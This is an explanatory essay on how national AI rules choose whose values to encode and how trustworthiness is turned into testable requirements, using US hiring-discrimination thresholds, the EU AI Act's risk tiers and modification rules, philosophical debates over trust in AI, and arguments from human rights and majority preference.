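# Whose values national AI rules should encode, and how trustworthiness can be specified in regulation

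## The two questions and the terms they use

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) tend to describe what they want in a small set of words: trustworthy, fair, transparent and safe. These words appear in statutes, technical standards, official guidance and the terms on which public bodies buy software. Together, these documents make up a state's national framework for AI. The European Union (EU) also has one because it legislates for its members.

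National AI rules raise the question of whose values they should reflect. People in the same country disagree about what counts as fair treatment, what a chatbot may say about politics, and how much risk is acceptable in a useful product. A government that promises value alignment, meaning that AI systems behave in line with a stated set of values, still has to explain whose values those are.

Another question is how anyone could check whether an AI system has a quality such as fairness. An inspector cannot find fairness just by examining the software, so somebody has to decide what to measure, how much of it is enough, and what evidence to accept.

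Parliaments can't settle all the values and leave only the checking to engineers, because setting the pass mark is also a choice about values. If a hiring tool may favour men by a little but not by a lot, whoever defines "a lot" decides how much unequal treatment the law allows, whether or not anyone elected them to decide it. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for human judgment in choosing both the metrics and "the precise threshold values for those metrics". NIST adds that analysis can show that a gain in privacy reduces accuracy, but how to resolve that trade-off depends on the values involved.

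Trustworthiness means deserving trust, which differs from being trusted, since people can rely on bad products and refuse good ones. Regulators usually define it by listing properties that a system should have. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, makes this approach more exact by drawing on the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone means believing that they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. Ferrario describes each AI system by a trustworthiness profile, the set of commitments that define what counts as working properly in its setting, and a trustworthiness level, a running score of how well the system meets them. Combining the commitments into a single score requires weighting them, which is another value judgement. If the level stays the same while accuracy rises and fairness falls, someone has judged that the gain in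 accuracy offsets the loss in fairness.

### Five steps from a word to a test

Specification turns a named value into something that can be checked. It has five steps: value, legal duty, metric, threshold and method of checking. Fairness in a hiring tool under US federal law is a convenient example, because American agencies had completed all five steps for ordinary job tests long before employers had AI.

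1. The value is fairness: an applicant's race or sex should not cost them the job.
2. The legal duty comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination in employment. As the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Supreme Court held in 1971 that the duty also covers neutral-looking requirements that fall harder on one group and have no significant bearing on the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact.
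3. The metric is a ratio. Take the share of applicants whom the tool passes in each group, and divide the lower share by the highest.
4. The threshold is four-fifths. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.
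5. The method of checking starts with the employer's own records. Where the ratio falls short, it goes on to a validation study, which gathers evidence that the tool's scores bear on how well people do the job. In court, the applicant has to prove that this particular practice caused the gap, and the employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

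Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool forwards 100 of the men and 76 of the women. The rates are 50% and 38%, and their ratio is 0.76. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so the employer has to justify the tool. The tool would have passed if it had forwarded four more women, or if the threshold were three-quarters. Arithmetic alone can't settle which threshold to use. A higher one makes more employers justify their tools, while a lower one leaves more rejected applicants without a justification. Comparing pass rates is also a choice, since other measures of fairness compare errors instead and can lead to the opposite conclusion.

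The EU's requirements for the same tool are less specific. Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on the subject, requires the data behind a hiring tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. It also requires measures to avoid and fix biases that could lead to unfair discrimination. But the Act gives no ratio to compute and no threshold such as 0.8. Its general rule on risk is similarly imprecise. After a provider (the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name) has taken its control measures, Article 9(5) requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", without giving a number or saying who judges.

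Software engineers face the same gap when they write requirements. Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025), in *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, sketch how a team might do this for such a hiring platform. The team collects the concerns of HR staff, data scientists, lawyers and regulators, then turns each one into an entry in a design document. Explainability becomes a rule that every decision must come with a plain-language explanation. Regulatory compliance becomes a rule that the system must comply with the AI Act, which leaves the legislature to specify what that requires. Fairness comes first among the concerns, but none of the sample entries covers it. The omission may mean little in a short paper that sets out a plan, but Villamizar and colleagues also call the translation into concrete requirements challenging.

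### A dispute that went back to step one

*Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), in the Daily Report, notes that employers and agencies worked with the Uniform Guidelines for nearly 50 years. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on the law, declared them unconstitutional. Its lawyers objected to the value behind the guidelines rather than to the fraction. They argue that the Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal outcomes, so a gap in outcomes matters only as evidence that the employer probably meant to discriminate.

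They also argue that, because nearly every job qualification favours some group, an employer who is liable for statistical disparities alone will start making decisions by race to avoid them. Their example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters had outperformed others on a promotion exam. The fire department risked one kind of lawsuit if it kept the results and another if it discarded them. It discarded them, and the Supreme Court held that doing so was unlawful discrimination. The office would therefore have courts presume that selection tests are job-related and require only that a test rationally serve a valid business purpose.

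Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the other side in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires, and warns that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. That warning has more force for software than for a written exam. If nobody chose the pattern a model uses to rank applicants, there will be little evidence of intent even when the gap is wide, so a test of intent will catch very little. The Office of Legal Counsel would presumably answer that Congress never set out to forbid gaps without intent.

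A statistician can report a ratio of 0.76, but whether that ratio is an injustice, a warning sign or nothing much depends on how one defines fairness. The EEOC plans to withdraw its own part of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Disparate impact would remain in the statute, so employers would still have the duty but no official threshold.

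### Where the vocabulary comes from

Three documents supplied most of the terms now in use. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented its guidelines after receiving more than 500 comments on a first draft (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The group called AI trustworthy when it is lawful, ethical and robust, and spelled this out in seven requirements. The guidelines came with an assessment list, which the group issued in final form in July 2020 after a pilot. Developers and deployers (parties that use a system) use the list to assess themselves. In terms of the five steps, the list goes from the value almost directly to the method of checking, with no pass mark in between.

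Six weeks after the guidelines, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles of its own. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. An informal group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings. By the time the Recommendation was revised in 2024, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The AI Act defines an "AI system" in almost the same words as the Recommendation.

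NIST then listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. It is now revising the framework. The table compares these characteristics with the EU group's seven requirements.

| EU expert group (2019) | Nearest match in NIST's framework (2023) |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
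| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

The two blanks mark topics for which NIST has no separate heading. It mentions human intervention when it discusses safety, and it says a safe system does not endanger the environment. The EU group has no heading for whether a system works. It puts accuracy and reliability under technical robustness, whereas NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. Under NIST's approach, a hiring tool whose scores don't predict job performance has already failed, whether or not it is biased. NIST also separates three ideas that the EU group keeps under transparency: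 what happened in a system, how it reached a decision, and why, in terms that mean something to the user.

Neither list has a heading for democracy or the rule of law, which the OECD put in its second principle. Neither contains a number, or an order of priority for cases where two items conflict. Expert bodies produced all three documents and consulted widely, but no electorate chose the items in them.

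Using the same terms can also hide disagreement about what they mean. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in about 2023. Six terms, including fairness and accountability, appeared in all five countries' guidance, but their definitions varied, including on what makes a system fair and who is responsible for an accident. Even within the US government, the Energy and Defense departments' ethics frameworks did not match.

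### Principles, laws, standards and purchasing rules

A word's legal force depends on the kind of document it appears in. Principles, like the OECD's, state what a government or company should aim for, and nobody can sue over them. A binding law creates duties that an authority or a court can enforce. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, observes that AI rules around the world consist mostly of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, but that the EU chose binding rules.

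Technical standards are documents in which specialist bodies set out how to build, measure or test something. Following one is normally voluntary, but a law can give legal effect to doing so. In the EU, for example, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows one is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers.

Purchasing rules are the conditions that a state attaches to its own contracts. They bind only those who want to sell to it, but they can control a product in detail because a buyer can specify whatever it likes. The US government has used them to require that the language models it buys be ideologically neutral, meaning that they should not favour a political or social doctrine. Ferrario gives a more ordinary example. Officials buying border-control systems for two airports find that the vendor wants a much higher fee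 for one system because it runs faster. Both systems are equally accurate, and passengers are standing in a queue anyway, so the officials treat the two as the same system and refuse the premium, in effect deciding that speed is not part of what makes the system adequate.

These instruments tend to work at different steps. Principles name the values and laws state the duties, while metrics and thresholds, when anyone supplies them, tend to come from standards or contracts. The most value-laden choice may therefore fall to the people least accountable to voters.

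### How the EU AI Act sorts systems by risk

Under Article 1, the purpose of the AI Act is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The wording is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the Act that includes this year's changes. Article 3 defines dozens of terms but not "trustworthy". The Act defines it indirectly, through the duties it imposes, which vary across four levels of risk.

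The EU bans the practices in the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, from December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems come next and carry the most extensive duties. They include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, along with safety components in infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots. Limited-risk systems face transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The Commission considers everything else, which is most AI, to carry minimal or no risk. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules.

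The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody calculates this for each CV sorter. Legislators mostly assigned risk levels in advance, by area of use. They included hiring because, according to Recital 57, such systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. That too is a judgement about which harms matter, and it comes before any metric.

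A provider of a high-risk system must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and must monitor the system once it is on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Leaseurope notes that, after a postponement this year, the duties for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools apply only from 2 December 2027. Ferrario describes a case where the rule on modifications could be awkward to apply. The provider of a hospital triage system retrains it during an outbreak and adds fairness constraints to protect older patients. Its accuracy stays the same, and the provider insists that nothing essential has changed, but many of the clinicians think it is a different system and want it reassessed. Ferrario's account supports the clinicians unless the original documentation allowed for such changes, because the new fairness commitments give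 the system a new trustworthiness profile that the old certificate doesn't cover.

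## What makes an AI system trustworthy: the philosophical arguments

In Ferrario's hospital example, some clinicians say they no longer trust the retrained triage system. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could ever have trusted it, rather than only relied on it. This matters for regulation because what a law should require of a "trustworthy" system depends on what trust adds to reliance.

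A hypothetical case helps to compare the answers. A city uses software to decide who qualifies for housing benefit. The software handles 10,000 applications a year and gets 9,800 of them right, which is better than the clerks it replaced. Some of the other 200 applicants lose money the law entitles them to. Their refusal letters give no reasons, and nobody at the office can reopen a case.

### Trust and reliance

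To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. People rely on seat belts and heating systems in this sense. Most philosophers think that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is.

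Annette Baier, whose 1986 essay on trust shaped much of the later debate, argued that failed reliance leaves people disappointed, while failed trust can leave them betrayed. *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) illustrates the difference with a case from Katherine Hawley. Your colleague John brings extra sandwiches to work every day, so you reasonably come to count on them. If one day he brings none, you may be disappointed, but you can't complain of betrayal, because he never owed you any.

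For Baier, trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards you. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, argued instead that I can trust you if it is in your own interest to take my interests into account. On this view, institutions can help to produce trustworthiness. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites Hardin for the point that contracts and audits can enforce it if they carry the threat of sanctions. Onora O'Neill emphasises evidence, arguing that before placing trust, people should look for signs that the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

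The city's system does badly on all of these accounts, but for different reasons. The software has no goodwill towards anyone. The city has little to lose from a wrongful refusal, which nobody can challenge and which saves it money. The 98% success rate shows competence on average, but applicants learn nothing about their own cases and cannot check the figure. Hardin's account points towards penalties for errors as a remedy, and O'Neill's towards evidence that an ordinary applicant can assess.

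Supplying evidence doesn't guarantee trust, though. Laux and colleagues cite O'Neill's example of the United Kingdom, which began requiring annual reports to Parliament on laboratory animal use in the hope that openness would make science more trustworthy. The reports seem only to have made the public more suspicious of scientists and drug companies.

### The argument that AI cannot be trustworthy

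Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher, sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. In a commentary published that year, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, Metzinger called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues set out the reasoning behind this kind of objection:

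1. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or honours moral obligations to that person.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If AI systems cannot be trustworthy, they cannot be untrustworthy either. Applying either word to software would be a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is.

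*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI can be relied on but not trusted. It breaks trust into five components. If A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, is vulnerable to what B does, may feel betrayed if B fails, and thinks B has the right sort of motive. AI can satisfy the first three. A passenger in a self-driving car may feel sure of arriving, may be right about the car's abilities, and will suffer if it crashes. But the car has no motives, and nobody can hold it responsible. Some theorists treat trust as a calculated prediction in which motives play no part, and AI meets every condition of that account. Ryan replies that the account describes reliance rather than trust.

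Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. If the city could answer complaints by pointing to its software's certificate, a wrongly refused applicant would be left with a program that can't apologise or repay the money.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is hard to dispute for a program that sorts benefit claims. Zanotti and colleagues grant it for current systems and leave open whether future ones might have intentions and free will. The first premise is more doubtful. It draws on cases of trust between people, but people also say they trust one car and distrust another. Ryan can dismiss this as loose talk, while Kelp and Simion can treat it as evidence. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that examples will settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about which relationships count as trust.

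A critic can reject the phrase "trustworthy AI" without rejecting the policy. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a 2020 op-ed in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh repeated that calling a technology trustworthy raises fundamental conceptual problems. They still described the Commission's emphasis on trustworthiness as "ethically laudable".

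### Replies that keep the term

Zanotti and colleagues first ask what the term "trustworthy" is for. In the EU guidelines, accuracy and resistance to attack fall under only one of the seven requirements, so the term evidently has to cover more than performance. The paper's example is software that detects skin cancer. Such systems have matched or beaten doctors in testing, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin, and it is often impossible to reconstruct how the software reached a diagnosis. It is therefore useful to have a word for systems that are reliable and also fair, reasonably transparent and open to human oversight.

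They then treat trust in AI as separate from trust between people, though the two share core features. In both, the trusted party must be reliable, but reliability is not enough, and the person who trusts takes a risk. The city's system is accurate but falls short by this standard, because its reasons are hidden and no human is in a position to correct it.

Ryan could accept each of these requirements and object only to the word "trustworthy", saying that the city, rather than the system, owes applicants an explanation. Zanotti and colleagues admit that a different term is possible. The remaining dispute is whether "trustworthy" misleads people into blaming or excusing a machine, which is an empirical question that more analysis of the concept won't answer.

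Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the first premise. They also complain that official lists of properties don't explain why each item belongs on the list. In their view, to be trustworthy is to have a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions. An artefact has a design function, which is what its makers intended it to do. It may also have an etiological function, which is what earlier examples of its kind did that explains why people still make them. When the two conflict, the etiological function prevails. For example, a cancer detector designed to ignore the most common tumours may work as designed, but it isn't trustworthy, because such detectors exist to find tumours.

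On this account, the need for explanation varies with the system. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring system probably has to be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system need not explain much to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. Housing benefit looks more like credit, because an applicant who knows the reason for a refusal can correct a form or send a missing document, and on that reading the city's system is untrustworthy.

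But on this reasoning, the obligation depends on the software's history. If cities keep buying such software because it is fast and cheap, explaining refusals has nothing to do with why it stays in use, and the supposed obligation disappears. Simion and Kelp support the obligation in the credit case by pointing to what borrowers need. That is a good reason for explanations, but it doesn't come from the history of credit scoring.

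J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise a related objection. YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and on Kelp and Simion's account it would then seem to be maximally trustworthy. In their later paper, Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gang member who promptly carries out a killing is a trustworthy gang member. They hold that moral norms govern whether and how people should use the recommender, but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

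The reply is consistent, but it makes their concept hard for a regulator to use. A legislature that certifies a system as trustworthy wants to say more than that it does its job, particularly when the job itself may be objectionable. Nyrup would instead derive an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. Officials who decide benefit claims ought to give reasons and correct mistakes, so the city's system would fail this test, and a regulator could establish that without asking why such software survives. Kelp and Simion object that factory machines also took over human roles, yet nobody thinks moral norms apply to those machines. The objection is weaker for benefit claims, because the role includes making a decision about a person and answering for it.

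### Trusting the institution behind the system

Even if trust can't apply to software, it can apply to the people and organisations around it. In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, a reply to Simion and Kelp, Song (2023) treats an AI system as part of a network. The network deserves trust if its technology is reliable and its people and institutions are trustworthy. This view keeps Baier's link between trust and goodwill while giving "trustworthy AI" a sensible meaning. It also fits Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's op-ed warning that governments or companies can misuse a robust, reliable and largely transparent system.

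Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat a group unjustly even when all its parts work well and the people in it mean well. In the housing office, the software is accurate and the staff may be kind, yet a wrongly refused applicant gets nowhere because no member of staff is responsible for hearing complaints. Someone therefore has to check how the network treats the people affected by its decisions. Drawing on O'Neill, Laux and colleagues similarly argue that people who can't assess the evidence themselves have to trust accountability mechanisms, which justify that trust only if somebody uses them.

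In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis (2024) widens the network to include programmers, the companies that control platforms, and the regulators who decide how to trade one value against another. This is probably the most useful view for legislators, since laws impose duties on people and organisations. The drawback is that testing the software alone can never show that it is trustworthy.

### The charge that the AI Act confuses trust with acceptable risk

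Laux and colleagues, writing about the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, argue that the EU took a much narrower view and treated trustworthiness as the acceptability of risk. They trace this conflation through three documents. The 2019 guidelines repeatedly relied on acceptability to apply their seven requirements, for instance in a question to developers about whether a system makes "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission identified lack of trust as a main obstacle to the spread of AI and promised rules that would give citizens confidence. In the 2021 proposal, it sought to ban systems with "unacceptable" risks and to require that the residual risks of high-risk systems be "acceptable". It also presented conformity assessment as the way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

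Taken together, these texts treat a high-risk system as trustworthy once someone judges its risks acceptable. In most cases the developer, who wants to sell the system, would make that judgment. Laux and colleagues call this a paternalistic model of regulation, in which experts decide for everyone else. They point out that the proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people the system makes decisions about.

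To find out what would justify trust in public-sector AI, Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 and found 541 different papers. Screening cut these to 109 and then to 71, of which 38 were mainly normative and 33 mainly empirical. Only 13 normative and nine empirical papers dealt with citizens' trust in public institutions as something to be explained or justified, and the review concentrates on those 22. The normative papers mostly favoured public accountability and participation. The empirical papers gave mixed results on whether transparency raises trust, and none covered people in the EU. Laux and colleagues stress that this is thin support for any confident statement about what makes Europeans trust AI.

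Laux and colleagues base their proposals on the view that institutions must keep earning trustworthiness through controls, communication and accountability. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarizes their main proposal as replacing a technocratic approach to risk assessment with a participatory one. They also want impartial intermediaries to carry out the checks that citizens can't. The proposed AI Act provided for outside assessors, known as notified bodies, and required them to be independent. But it also let providers choose and pay their assessor, which gives an assessor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient.

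Laux and colleagues see a danger in labelling AI "trustworthy", because people may trust a system more than it deserves. For example, people may feel reassured that a human is involved in a decision even if that human has almost no influence on it. They also cite research in which discrimination by an algorithm provoked less outrage than discrimination by a person. An official label of trustworthiness could make that worse.

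### Whether a law needs a theory of trust

A legislator might reply that none of this philosophy is necessary. Passengers use lifts because inspectors have checked the cables, and lift regulation works without a theory of trust. Perhaps AI law likewise needs only to state when reliance on a system is justified.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* interprets the Act along these lines. On this reading, a system's risk determines which signs of trustworthiness it needs and how much scrutiny it gets, but doesn't define trustworthiness. The CE marking, which shows conformity with EU rules, serves as a shortcut for people who can't examine the system themselves. *Beyond trustworthy AI* adds that the final Act sets no explicit goal concerning human trust, in which case the lack of a theory of trust would hardly make the Act fail.

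Bareis is less forgiving, arguing that the EU's documents never define trust and so use the word in a slightly circular way, with AI becoming trustworthy because the EU has regulated it. This is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but the missing definition need not weaken the duties, since an inspector can enforce a duty to keep logs without a definition of trust.

The comparison with lifts also fails because passengers and inspectors agree about what a working lift does, whereas the city and its applicants may not agree about what a working benefits system does. If the system only has to decide correctly, 98% accuracy may justify relying on it, but if it also has to treat people as having a claim they can press, it doesn't work at all for the 200 who get a wrong answer. Legislators have to choose between these descriptions before they can specify when reliance is justified. Theories of trust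 are useful for making that choice because they cover conditions that an accuracy test leaves out.

Risk regulation could incorporate some of those conditions. Since the Act covers fundamental rights, an assessor could count the lack of any appeal as a harm. It would be an unusual risk, though, because applicants are certain to have no appeal. The final Act also goes further than the proposal Laux and colleagues examined. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. This would help the city's applicants, although an explanation doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the case.

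So the conflation charge is overstated if it means that the Act equates trustworthiness with low risk alone. It is much stronger as an objection to who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The final text still doesn't specify who decides this for residual risk, and a provider may have a very different idea of an acceptable error rate from someone who has lost their rent money because of an error.

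### Connecting norms to the parts of a system

A legislature that has settled on its conditions for trustworthiness must still convey them to software developers. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, argue that work on two kinds of trustworthiness has developed with little contact between the fields. Engineers work on functional trustworthiness, meaning how to build reliable and safe systems, while lawyers and ethicists work on normative trustworthiness, meaning which rules a system should obey. Earlier research on the EU's data protection law found that developers struggled to relate its requirements to technical choices, and Di Scala and colleagues expect the same problem with the AI Act.

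One proposal is a shared formal vocabulary. A developer would describe each component by its function, such as ranking items or predicting labels, and link that function to aspects of trustworthiness through relations such as "supports" or "negatively affects". For example, a recommender supports robustness by behaving consistently but may worsen bias by favouring already popular items.

For the city, an entry might list the classifier as supporting accuracy and negatively affecting transparency. That would at least show the developer the conflict. The developer still wouldn't learn from it how much accuracy makes up for a refusal without reasons, and the missing appeals procedure might not appear at all, since it isn't a component of the software. Di Scala and colleagues have only an initial design for the language, and they say it should inform assessments but never act as a stamp of approval.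 They also note a possible circularity, since technical limits can change the norms that developers are trying to meet.

### When an updated system counts as a new one

An assessment covers a system as it stood on a particular day, but providers keep updating their systems. Article 3(23) of the AI Act addresses this by defining a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Under Recital 128, regulators should treat the modified system as a new AI system.

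Ferrario's criterion is stricter. A system remains the same over time only if it keeps the same function, set of commitments and overall trustworthiness score. Two systems at a single time are identical if they match on all three. For stand-alone systems such as benefits software, Ferrario finds no test in the Act for whether two systems are identical at a single time. This matters in the triage case, where the provider has licensed its system to twelve institutions and the hospital's own engineers have altered their copy. If that copy fails, the authorities must decide whether the other eleven institutions have the same system and need the same correction. EU medicines law does have a concept for such comparisons. It lets a manufacturer skip some trials for a product "essentially similar" to an authorised one, though Ferrario considers such wording imprecise too.

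Suppose the city did have an appeals officer when its software passed assessment, but later abolished the post. The code and its accuracy are unchanged. If the chance to contest a decision was among the system's commitments, this is no longer the system the assessor approved, by Ferrario's criterion. The Act's definition fits less well, because it begins with "a change to an AI system" and the city has changed only its staffing. A lawyer could argue that the city now complies less well because the Act requires human oversight, but that argument depends on treating the staff as part of the system.

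Read strictly, Ferrario's criterion has its own problem, since a repair that raises accuracy from 98% to 99% could raise the overall score and so turn the software into a different system. Ferrario allows for a score that small changes don't affect, and for updates that the provider planned in advance. That avoids constant reassessment but gives providers a reason to prefer a coarse score and broadly worded plans. Ferrario therefore recommends standardised, auditable reports on trustworthiness and statements of intended purpose precise enough to test. For the benefits software, the statement would have to specify whether the purpose is to decide claims correctly or to decide them in a way that applicants can challenge.

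## Whose values should count: the competing answers

To decide whether benefits software must let applicants contest a refusal, a legislature needs a view of what the state owes them. It could take that view from human rights and the constitution, from what most citizens prefer, from principles that people of differing outlooks can all accept, from a national tradition, or from the people most affected. It could also stay neutral and leave values to developers and users.

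An example shows how these answers differ. In an imaginary country, anyone may legally publish a pamphlet arguing that a religion's teachings are false or that its clergy abuse their power. Parliament is considering a bill that would make every public chatbot refuse to help write such pamphlets, although publishing them would stay legal.

### Three places where values enter

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three decisions as one. A legislature must decide which values justify having a law at all and which should govern how it makes the rules, such as who votes and whom officials must consult. It may also decide that an AI system's outputs should express certain values, but it doesn't have to.

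A law that New York's governor signed in October 2026 bars particular harms without restricting opinions. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists what companies may no longer offer to under-18s, including chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency or encourage self-harm. Elected politicians made the law to protect children, but it doesn't require chatbots to profess a view about childhood. The religion bill, by contrast, would bar one side of an argument that adults may lawfully have.

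### Human rights and the constitution

The AI Act, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI all require some form of assessment against human rights, as *UDHRBench* (2026) points out. The main attraction of rights is that, as *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) observes, human rights law has force whatever a particular population prefers.

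Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people can support the same rights for different reasons. Some hold human life sacred, some see rights as a contract between state and citizen, and others think rights prevent harm. A constitution has the further advantage that a country's own institutions adopted it and its own courts enforce it. But constitutions differ, and one that establishes a state religion may conflict with an international treaty.

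UN bodies would almost certainly reject the chatbot bill. The UN Human Rights Committee, an independent body, supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2011, it concluded that bans on showing disrespect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, are incompatible with the Covenant unless they target advocacy of religious hatred that amounts to incitement (UN News, 2011). It added that states may not use such bans to stop criticism of religious leaders. The campaign group Humanists UK reports in *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024) that the UN Secretary-General has since reaffirmed that blasphemy laws violate human rights.

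The Covenant protects seeking and receiving ideas as well as expressing them, so defenders of the bill would have a weak argument if they said that it punishes no citizen and that people can still write their pamphlets unaided. A state that barred print shops from printing lawful pamphlets would be restricting speech even if everyone could still write by hand.

A better objection is that rights bodies disagree. Cox (2020), in *Justifying blasphemy laws*, calls the committee's view widely shared, but the European Court of Human Rights has upheld Austrian, British and Turkish laws against blasphemy or religious insult. It cited respect for believers' feelings, according to Religion Dispatches' *United Nations Affirms the Human Right to Blaspheme*. Rights can also conflict with one another, and Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, argue that a democratic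 process has to decide between them.

As *UDHRBench* notes, international law doesn't let states balance the bans on slavery, torture and arbitrary detention against other goods. States may restrict freedom of expression, however, if they can show that the restriction is necessary. Human rights therefore put the burden of proof on the bill's supporters but don't quite settle the argument.

Human rights are less useful for deciding what an AI system should output. Gabriel points out that human rights doctrine mainly governs how states treat individuals, so it is unclear how an artificial agent should apply it. A chatbot that had to defend every right would also refuse to help a law student with an ordinary assignment, such as making the best case against a right to privacy.

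### The preferences of the majority

Voting treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. It also gives the losers a reason to comply. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for accepting a decision one thinks is wrong. People defer to a surgeon because the surgeon probably knows better, whereas they accept an election result because the procedure was fair.

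The usual support for the claim that a majority is also more likely to be right is Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem assumes that each voter independently has the same probability *p* of judging a question correctly. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With *p* = 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. If *p* is below one half, a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero as the group grows. With *p* = 0.4, the figures are 35% and about 2%.

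Machine-learning researchers have used this reasoning to explain how a model trained on labels from ordinary workers can recognise faces better than the workers do. Somebody can check those answers, but Schuster and Kilov argue that moral expertise lacks such a check. Two dermatologists who disagree about a mole can send it for a biopsy, but no comparable test shows whether a person is more likely to be right than wrong about insulting a religion.

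Schuster and Kilov also deny that collecting many people's moral judgements makes a system's decisions politically legitimate, because the public is only providing input, not deciding. This matters for national rules because an elected parliament and a model tuned to survey answers could both be said to represent "what the majority wants", but only the parliament's members have to seek re-election. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats human preferences as evidence about alignment but not as its final standard. Combining preferences also has a mathematical problem, Arrow's theorem, which the next section explains.

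If most citizens want the chatbot bill, this answer allows it. Their position is odd, though, because the same majority has left the pamphlets lawful, so its representatives would have to explain what a chatbot adds. One difference may be scale, since one person could produce thousands of different pamphlets in an afternoon. That is an argument for limiting bulk output, but the bill would stop someone from using a chatbot to write even a single page.

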